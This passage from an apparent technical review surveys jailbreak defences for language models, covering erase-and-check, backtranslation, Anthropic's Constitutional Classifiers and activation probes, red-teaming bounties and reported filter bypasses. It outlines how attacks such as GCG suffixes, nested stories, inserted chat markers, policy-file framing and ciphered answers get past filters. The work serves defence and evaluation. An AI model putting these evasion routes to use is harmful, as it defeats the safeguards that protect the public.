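$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check flags } P \oplus u] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{filter flags } P]$$

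Running the filter on plain harmful requests is enough to find the guaranteed detection rate. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on the 520 requests in AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned, it was 100% on 120 requests held out of training. Without erasing, when DistilBERT saw only the full prompt, a 20-token GCG suffix aimed at it cut its detection rate from 100% to zero.

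Each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the versions of a prompt are similar, so the errors overlap. Kumar and colleagues also told Llama 2 to treat incomplete requests as harmless and trained DistilBERT on fragments of safe prompts. Erase-and-check then passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

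Those prompts were mostly short general-knowledge questions written by ChatGPT, which are easy to recognise as safe. In Ji and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, erase-and-check stopped attacks better than any other defence, reducing the attack success rate to 0% for GCG, 10% for PAIR and 2% for AutoDAN. But the share of instructions Vicuna followed fell from 46.8% to 22.9%, a drop they attributed to false positives.

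The guarantee also requires much more computation if the attacker can put text anywhere in the prompt. The defence must try deleting every possible block of up to $d$ tokens if the attacker inserts a single block, and every combination of up to $d$ tokens if the inserted tokens are scattered. A 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens missing, and a 100-token prompt has about 1.3 billion. Even with DistilBERT and very short prompts, checking all combinations of up to six tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. A faster variant for the suffix case, which checks a random 30% of the versions, still caught over 90% of GCG attacks on the filter, but it has no guarantee.

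Erase-and-check blocks a prompt if it classifies any version as harmful, whereas SmoothLLM follows the majority. With a 20-token suffix and a limit of 20 deletions, only the last version is free of the suffix, so the other 20 could outvote it. Kumar and colleagues proved that a majority rule could guarantee protection only against suffixes up to half as long as the deletion limit. They could use the stricter rule because the guarantee only has to cover harmful prompts disguised as harmless, since nobody gains by making their own harmless prompt look harmful.

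A majority vote over altered copies of a prompt can be guaranteed to withstand any attack of limited size if each copy omits enough of the prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses a classifier to judge random subsets of the prompt's meaningful tokens. The guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to contain nothing from the attacker. If the attacker controls 20 of 100 such tokens, a random subset of three avoids all 20 about 51% of the time, but a subset of four does so only about 40% of the time, so the classifier would have to recognise a harmful request from three random tokens.

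None of these guarantees covers a fluent prompt with harmful meaning spread throughout it. *Breaking the Assumptions* points out that such a prompt has no short suffix for SmoothLLM to damage or for erase-and-check to remove, so it does not meet the conditions for either guarantee.

### Backtranslation

An attacker controls the prompt but has less control over the wording of the answer. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes testing the model on a request inferred from its answer. The model first responds to the user's prompt. If it doesn't refuse, a second model reads only the answer and guesses what request could have produced it, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several. The protected model then responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal instead of the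 first answer. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer.

In one example, PAIR disguised a request for a plan to steal from a charity as a criminal mastermind's assignment, and GPT-3.5 wrote the plan. Altering characters in the text or paraphrasing it left the story intact, and GPT-3.5 complied again. Backtranslation produced a direct request to steal from a high-value target, which GPT-3.5 refused.

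A bad guess could lead the defence to refuse a harmless prompt. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues check how probable the first answer is, given the guessed request. If the average log probability per token is below −2 (a typical token probability of about 14%), they ignore the guess and return the first answer. This check raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench from 6.11 to 6.34, still below the 6.80 it had without the defence.

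They report the share of attacks that fail, which converts to these attack success rates on Vicuna-13B:

| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 8% | 16% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 96% | 76% | 70% | 4% |
| PAIR, prepared without the defence | 92% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| PAIR, run against the defence | 92% | 98% | 96% | 44% |

An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the maximum harm rating of 10, so the true rates may be higher. The last row is the most informative because it shows what happened when PAIR could revise its prompts against the whole system. SmoothLLM and paraphrasing gave Vicuna no protection, while backtranslation still stopped more than half of the attacks. On Llama 2 13B, which is better at refusing harmful requests, PAIR succeeded only 6% of the time against backtranslation. Wang and colleagues did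 not adapt GCG or AutoDAN to the defence.

Backtranslation roughly doubles the time needed for an answer. Most of the extra time goes on the second response, which the user never sees. Stopping that response after 20 tokens, enough to recognise a refusal, cut the average time on MT-Bench from 87 seconds to 50. The average was 42 seconds without a defence and 128 with SmoothLLM.

Like paraphrasing, backtranslation depends on the model's ordinary refusals. It can also fail if the answer itself is disguised, for example in a cipher that the second model can't read.

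### Why authors classify these methods differently

Robey and colleagues call SmoothLLM an algorithm to mitigate jailbreaks in their abstract, then say in the next sentence that it detects adversarial inputs. Later authors have used different criteria to choose between the two labels.

Zhao and colleagues classify defences by their outcome. A method counts as detection if it blocks harmful content, typically with a fixed refusal, and as mitigation if it makes the model generate a safer answer. By this definition, backtranslation is detection and SmoothLLM is mitigation. Wang and colleagues classify defences by how they counter the attack. Their "denoising" class includes backtranslation, SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, semantic smoothing, paraphrasing and retokenization, because all of them try to remove the adversarial part of a prompt. Ji and colleagues classify erase-and-check as detection.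 *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) uses three classes instead of two, and places perplexity filters under detection and paraphrasing under input preprocessing.

Robey and colleagues describe a variant of SmoothLLM that uses the altered copies only for the vote and can then return the model's answer to the original prompt. With this variant, GCG's success rate stayed at or below 2% on four models, and performance on harmless instructions matched that of the undefended model. The variant can't work quite as described, because it would return the original, jailbroken answer when the model had refused the altered copies. A working version would return the original answer only if the model had not refused the copies, which would make it a detector even though it alters the prompt in the same way as standard SmoothLLM.

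The important difference for an ordinary user is whether the model answers the original prompt or an altered copy. SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing return an answer to an altered copy, as paraphrasing does, while erase-and-check and backtranslation either leave the answer to the original prompt unchanged or block it.

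## Trained input and output filters: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A perplexity filter lets through a plainly worded request for a chemical weapon because the text is not unusual. A trained filter can block that request, and can also allow a pasted error message that a perplexity filter would block. Developers train a model on many texts labelled harmful or harmless until it predicts the labels, so it learns to respond to what a text is about.

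A trained input filter judges the user's request, and a trained output filter judges the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. An output filter depends much less on how the attacker worded the prompt, because very different attacks, such as a GCG suffix and a story inside a story, produce much the same instructions when they succeed.

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was one of the first widely used guard models. Meta's researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to read a prompt or an answer together with a list of forbidden categories, label the text safe or unsafe, and name the category if it is unsafe. An operator can change the list without retraining the model because the list is part of the model's prompt.

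A trained filter is a neural network, so an attacker who can compute its gradients can use them to search for text that fools it. Kumar and colleagues did this to their own DistilBERT filter, using GCG. A company can make this search harder by keeping its filters' parameters secret. Filtering the output as well makes it even harder, because the attacker then has to influence text that the chatbot writes.

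### From written rules to training data

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed tests of such filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. They were mainly concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An amateur trying to make one would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and usually couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little use.

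The filters start from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary English that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. The harmless list reduces false positives by giving the classifier examples that are acceptable but close to the forbidden topics.

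Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data in several steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Automatic transformations multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or placing them inside known jailbreaks.
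4. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
5. The researchers add harmless conversations collected from contractors.

Anthropic then fine-tuned one language model as the input classifier and another as the output classifier. Developers can cover a new danger by rewriting the rules and generating new data, without having to collect examples by hand. More training data, more kinds of transformation and larger classifiers generally improved detection.

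Each classifier catches some attacks that the other misses. The output classifier catches many attacks that disguise the request, including GCG. An attacker might instead ask for the answer in a form that the output classifier can't interpret, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block such requests.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually display an answer as they generate it, and a filter that checked only finished answers would delay the display. The output classifier therefore gives a new score after every token. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

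Let $p_t$ be the classifier's estimate, after $t$ tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. Let $y$ be 1 for a harmful training example and 0 for a harmless one. For an answer of $T$ tokens, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,y\log p_t + (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

The sum penalises wrong estimates at every position, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, trains the classifier to keep predicting the text, which helps prevent overfitting.

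The system can't resume an answer that it has stopped, so in practice the highest score so far decides the outcome. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. If $\sigma(z_t)$ is the probability based on the score at token $t$ alone, they used

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

and raised $\omega$ from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because each estimate then teaches the classifier about only its highest-scoring token.

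An answer might reveal something dangerous before its score crosses the threshold. To check, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. If the output classifier had blocked an answer, they kept only the text a user would have seen before the block. A language model judged the remaining text harmful in 117 cases, about 1.2% of all attempts.

### The automated test

For their main automated test, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. They built thousands of jailbreak attempts for ten such questions by combining known techniques with new ones. They kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, and tested on techniques they had left out of the training data.

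The classifiers raised the share of attempts blocked from 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone to 95%, and no single technique got answers to all ten questions from the protected system. The 95% may be slightly optimistic because the researchers had chosen the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak collection within set limits on false positives.

On real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 sampled conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to computation, nearly all of it for reading input. An average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so the input classifier processed 97% of the tokens the two classifiers read.

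Sharma and colleagues also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the filter, with instructions and sometimes worked examples but no fine-tuning. All three versions let more attacks through than the trained classifiers, refused more ordinary traffic and took more computation.

### Human red-teaming

Sharma and colleagues had earlier paid people to attack (red-team) a prototype. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

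To grade the answers, the researchers listed the key information in a helpful-only model's answer to each question. A model then checked how much of that information the jailbroken answer contained. An answer counted as a success if its score was at least half the average score of the helpful-only answers.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the most successful tester managed six across all their reports. One report at first appeared to answer all ten because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

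The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 0.38% figure is for the later version, which these testers did not attack, so the red-teaming does not show that a filter with so few refusals could withstand thousands of hours of human effort.

In a rerun of a random tenth of the testers' prompts, the attack success rate was 14% for the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. Even the helpful-only model gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because testers had often changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer dangerous. An improved system for the same topics refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic and had a lower attack success rate than the prototype, but the attacks it faced were written for a different system.

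Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate what partial success would be worth to an attacker. Suppose that making a weapon takes 50 steps, and that a fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step while a half-detailed one gives 50%. Without filters, every answer is fully detailed. With them, by analogy with the most successful tester, 60% of answers are fully detailed and the rest half-detailed. The chances of completing all 50 steps are then

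$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5)^{50} = 0.77^{50} \approx 0.000002$$

The filters would cut the attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 36,000 (the paper's simulated figure is somewhat higher). Sharma and colleagues say this is only an illustration. The calculation allows the attacker only one try at each step, although a real attacker could ask again after a failure, and it treats all steps as independent and equally hard. But it shows why a filter can be useful against long projects even if people regularly get past it on single questions.

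### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamed the 2025 design again, with thresholds that refused few harmless requests. They found that judging prompts and answers separately had left gaps, because a prompt and its answer can each look harmless but be harmful together. Attacks that exploited these gaps usually made the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of very difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%.

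The testers now had eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the 2025 design over 695,000 queries. Four of these worked on all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find. So at a practical refusal rate, the 2025 design did have universal jailbreaks, at least by the half-detail standard.

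The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It first checks the prompt alone, then checks each new batch of tokens in the chatbot's answer along with the prompt and the answer so far. This needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well in the new role. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now processed the answers.

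Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. One of them, which took 100 hours to find, got the model to answer all eight questions. Testers had found 13 in the first system, but with about three times as many queries, so the rate per query fell by about half.

Even that difference could be due to chance. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, 15 discoveries would have split at least this unevenly in the new system's favour about a quarter of the time. Adding the two later systems in the same paper, which also judge the whole exchange, makes the evidence somewhat stronger. The three together had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the 2025 design. The comparison is still rough because the tests also differed in other ways, such as the protected model and some of the questions and rewards.

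### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues next put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. Any exchange the small classifier flags as suspicious goes to the larger one, which determines whether to block it. A false alarm in the first stage uses a little extra computation but does not affect the user, so the operator can set the first threshold low.

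The small classifier needs about a third as much computation as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. Relative to running the large classifier on everything, the cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it. With newer models and a more efficient pipeline as well, the two-stage system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier.

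Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No single jailbreak in the bounty programme got the system to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this intermediate system, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that well-equipped specialists would find, and this one may have missed some on the other systems too.

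### Probes that read the model's activations

The first stage accounted for most of the computation, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a method that needed even less. They turned to the chatbot's internal activations, the lists of numbers that represent what it has read and written so far. The chatbot has already produced these, so a filter can use them with almost no extra computation.

The filter is a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the estimated probability of harm is

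$$p_t = \sigma\left(W^\top \psi_t + b\right)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual way of training such a probe. At the same false positive rate, a probe with either change let through fewer attacks than a probe with neither, and a probe with both let through the fewest. The first change was to average the scores over 16 tokens during training, which reduces the effect of a single token that scores high for no good reason. If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −3, the average is about −2.2, and the probe still classifies the passage as harmless.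 In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which requires storing only one number.

The second change is needed because each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared paragraph, because its label is "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each token by

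$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score, and set the constant $\tau$ to 1. If the harmless opening scores −4 and the harmful passage scores 4, a token in the opening counts about 3,000 times less than one in the passage. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty, as it should, because a single alarm can stop an answer.

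The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. At the same false positive rate on general conversations, it did better than the two-stage system's small classifier and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe worked best when it used every layer of the model, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, while the probe's mistakes overlapped less with theirs, presumably because it uses different information.

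### The production system

The final system uses the probe as the first stage. When its score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For a month starting in December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of this traffic on to the next stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

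Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. None of their jailbreaks got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computation, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
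| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in computation. The production system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the chatbot, compared with the roughly 24% that Sharma and colleagues estimated for their 2025 design.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the fall therefore came before the change of design, probably through better data and different thresholds.

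The robustness result is encouraging but rests on a single discovery. Only one or two more would raise the production system's rate to those of the two earlier systems. Cunningham and colleagues also do not report an attack on the production system by experts like those who broke the two-stage system.

### A narrow set of dangers

Both papers report such low refusal rates partly because the filters target so few kinds of content. The 2025 rules for chemical weapons list harmful requests that the classifier should let through because they are unrelated to chemistry, including requests about counterfeiting money, phishing, fake identity cards and computer viruses. A jailbreak for counterfeiting instructions, like the one Jain and colleagues used to illustrate retokenization, would pass this filter by design, and only the model's own refusal training could stop it.

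Wider coverage leads to more false alarms. For some time, Anthropic's filters blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June announcement of two versions of a much more capable model, describes a broader set. The classifiers on Fable 5, the version for general use, cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Anthropic warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of traffic.

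Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive by having a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests to Fable 5 that a classifier flags. The user receives a notice, and a harmless question flagged by mistake can still get a good answer. The fallback model has its own refusal training, and even if it complies with a harmful request, it can offer less expert help with causing harm.

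The written rules also let Anthropic narrow the coverage later. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. By August, Fable 5 could answer ordinary questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but it still fell back to a weaker model for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their work.

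OpenAI also used two-stage filters in 2025, for GPT-5 and its ChatGPT agent. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast first model that checks whether content concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second model that uses more compute to examine the content the first one flags. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of topics. OpenAI's first stage would therefore send a student's biology homework to the second, while Anthropic's would normally clear it.

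### Reported failures in 2026

Before Fable 5 launched, a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak of its filters, although Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Within days of the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak.

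Researchers at Amazon reported that they had bypassed the filters and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and responded by placing export controls on the model on June 12, three days after its release. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

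Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) presents the bypass as minor. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others can check the claim because most of the models it names were publicly available.

The explanation depends on what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a truly dangerous request has to get much further past the filter. A jailbreak may unlock only material within this margin. Anthropic put the Amazon bypass in that category and distinguished it from narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them. A wider margin gives more protection but blocks more requests from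 honest users.

Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Because the 99% figure covers one known technique, it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block unreported attacks. The speed of the repair is perhaps more reassuring, because an operator can replace a separate classifier without retraining the chatbot.

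Later releases kept the same arrangement. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable in that field, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In November 2026, Anthropic again offered one underlying model in two versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

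## Both kinds of defence against the same attacks

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, attack prompts and criteria for success. For example, Anthropic's filters were tested on questions about chemical weapons, while SmoothLLM was tested on GCG suffixes attached to AdvBench requests. A few studies have tested detection and mitigation defences on the same prompts.

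### The SafeDecoding comparison

In February 2024, Xu and colleagues compared their own defence, SafeDecoding, with six others on Vicuna and Llama 2. They used 50 AdvBench requests to generate GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts for each model, but did not generate new prompts for each defence. They also used DeepInception's ready-made story template, a set of semi-automatically written prompts called SAP30, and 77 jailbreak templates from the internet. These are the attack success rates on Vicuna:

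| Defence | Plain AdvBench requests | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | SAP30 | Internet templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 100% | 88% | 88% | 100% | 83% | 40% |
| Perplexity filter | 8% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 100% | 83% | 40% |
| Self-examination | 0% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 88% | 16% | 12% |
| Paraphrasing | 14% | 20% | 70% | 26% | 100% | 58% | 32% |
| Retokenization | 30% | 42% | 76% | 76% | 100% | 72% | 53% |
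| Safety reminder | 0% | 42% | 70% | 48% | 100% | 45% | 35% |
| Example of a refusal | 0% | 70% | 80% | 54% | 100% | 47% | 38% |
| SafeDecoding | 0% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

The perplexity filter stopped GCG completely and had no effect on the other five attacks. Paraphrasing stopped fewer GCG attacks but reduced the success of every attack except DeepInception. Its effect on PAIR is surprisingly large for a fluent attack, but these PAIR prompts were fixed and could not be revised in response to the defence. In the backtranslation tests, PAIR succeeded 96% of the time when it could revise its prompts against a paraphraser.

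Self-examination was the strongest of the older defences. It checks the model's answer, so the attacker's wording matters less. It was weaker against DeepInception, perhaps because that attack produces stories in which the harmful content looks like part of the plot. Self-examination lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score only from 6.70 to 6.48, but it lowered Llama 2's from 6.38 to 1.31. Showing Llama 2 an example of a refusal lowered its score to 3.96.

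SafeDecoding uses a second copy of the model, which Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For each of the first two tokens of an answer, it considers only tokens that both copies rank highly, and scores each token $x$ as

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability, $p'$ is the fine-tuned copy's, and $\alpha$ is 3. Suppose an attack gives "Sure" a probability of 80% in the original model and 60% in the copy, while "I", the start of "I cannot", has 15% and 35%. Both copies prefer "Sure", but the combined scores are 20% for "Sure" and 75% for "I", so the answer starts as a refusal.

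The researchers also used the fine-tuned copy as a detector, by asking it to classify each prompt. On Vicuna, GCG still succeeded 30% of the time, AutoDAN 70% and DeepInception 98%, far more often than against SafeDecoding, which used the same copy. On Llama 2 the detector had almost no effect, because the model often answered the prompt instead of classifying it. The comparison somewhat favours mitigation, since the researchers had trained the copy to refuse requests, not to classify them.

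### Errors of the keyword judge

All the success rates in the table come from a keyword judge, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, even if the model misunderstood the request and wrote something harmless. This matters most for defences that garble the prompt.

The harm ratings of 1 to 5 that Xu and colleagues obtained from GPT-4 make it possible to estimate the size of the error. If a share $f$ of answers gets the top rating, the others still score at least 1 each, so the average score $h$ is at least $1 + 4f$. Therefore

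$$f \le \frac{h-1}{4}$$

| Test | Success by keyword judge | Average harm score | Largest possible share rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, plain requests, no defence | 8% | 1.34 | 8.5% |
| Vicuna, plain requests, paraphrasing | 14% | 1.58 | 14.5% |
| Vicuna, plain requests, retokenization | 30% | 1.58 | 14.5% |
| Vicuna, GCG, paraphrasing | 20% | 1.80 | 20% |
| Vicuna, GCG, retokenization | 42% | 1.58 | 14.5% |
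| Llama 2, DeepInception, no defence | 10% | 1.18 | 4.5% |
| Llama 2, DeepInception, retokenization | 40% | 1.16 | 4% |

On plain requests, at least half of the apparent successes under retokenization got less than the top rating, and many were probably confused answers. The average harm score still rose from 1.34 to 1.58, so retokenization seems to have weakened Vicuna's refusals, though by much less than the jump in apparent success rate from 8% to 30% suggests. By the keyword count, retokenization let through twice as many GCG attacks as paraphrasing, but its average harm score was lower. On Llama 2, retokenization appeared to quadruple DeepInception's success rate, but the harm score fell slightly.

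The keyword judge can also miss harmful answers. With SafeDecoding on Guanaco, it counted only 2% of DeepInception attacks as successful, but the average harm score was 2.54. Since the maximum score is 5, at least 38% of the answers must have scored above 1. The likely cause is answers that first refuse and then comply, which Xu and colleagues found in 31 of 250 responses. The judge counts these as safe because they contain a refusal phrase.

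Some researchers still use keyword judges. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) first reported attack success rates of 16.8% on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B using one. Most of this apparent difference in safety arose because the judge's list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, while Llama 3.1 wrote at least 49 of its refusals with curly ones. Correcting those 49 alone would lower its rate to about 21%. When a language model judged the content instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

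The second judge also has problems. It labelled 29.1% of all answers at least partly harmful but only 2.6% fully harmful, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The study also includes a small test of defences, but its results deserve little weight because it used only 20 prompts per model and the faulty keyword judge. Paraphrasing appeared to cut the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 from 45% to 5% and to raise it on Mistral-7B from 50% to 60%.

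### The same defences on newer models

*SafeBehavior* (2025) describes a defence in which the model checks the user's intent and then its own answer, and it partly repeats the 2024 comparison. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with five attacks, including GCG and DeepInception. The perplexity filter again stopped every GCG prompt. Paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate from 44% to 4% on Qwen and from 64% to 12% on Mistral.

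Paraphrasing also worked well against IFSJ, which inserts a chat system's special markers into the prompt. The attack's success rate fell from 50% to 4% on Qwen and from 74% to 10% on Mistral, presumably because a paraphrase leaves the markers out. Paraphrasing did almost nothing against PPPI, which presents the request as a policy file the model should obey, a claim that a paraphrase can easily keep. PPPI's success rate fell only from 84% to 78% on Qwen and from 62% to 60% on Mistral.

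Self-examination did much less damage to these models than to Llama 2. Qwen kept 99% or more of its score on a reduced version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With retokenization it kept 77% to 80%, depending on the scoring method, a loss that the 2024 study had not measured. SafeDecoding did much worse than in its original tests. Qwen kept only 55% to 70% of its score, and PPPI still succeeded 78% of the time. In both studies, the defence that the study itself proposed performed best overall, so reruns by other researchers are useful.

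Some of the newer results are also odd. The perplexity filter reduced DeepInception's success rate from 74% to 6% on Qwen but only from 16% to 14% on Mistral. The filter should have blocked roughly the same prompts for both models, because DeepInception uses a fixed template and GPT-2 computed the perplexity in both cases.

### Running time

Xu and colleagues measured the average time to generate each token, relative to the same model with no defence:

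| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Safety reminder | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Example of a refusal | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Retokenization | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| SafeDecoding | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Self-examination | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Paraphrasing | 1.80 | 2.15 |

Paraphrasing is slow because a second model has to rewrite the whole prompt before the first can start answering. Retokenization only splits the text differently, but this makes the input longer and takes slightly more work to process. The perplexity filter apparently saved time because a flagged prompt gets a stock apology instead of a generated answer. Most prompts in this test were attacks, so an operator should not expect the same saving on ordinary traffic.

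Later measurements agree about paraphrasing. Niloy and Rahaman found that it raised the average time per query on Mistral from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds, a factor of about 1.7. For the detectors, *SelfGrader* (2026) lists latencies of 0.20 seconds for a perplexity filter, 0.71 for Llama Guard on prompts and 0.82 for Llama Guard on answers. Latency also depends on prompt length. In the *SafeBehavior* tests, the perplexity filter was usually among the fastest defences but was among the slowest against Papillon, an attack with long prompts.

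### CASCADE

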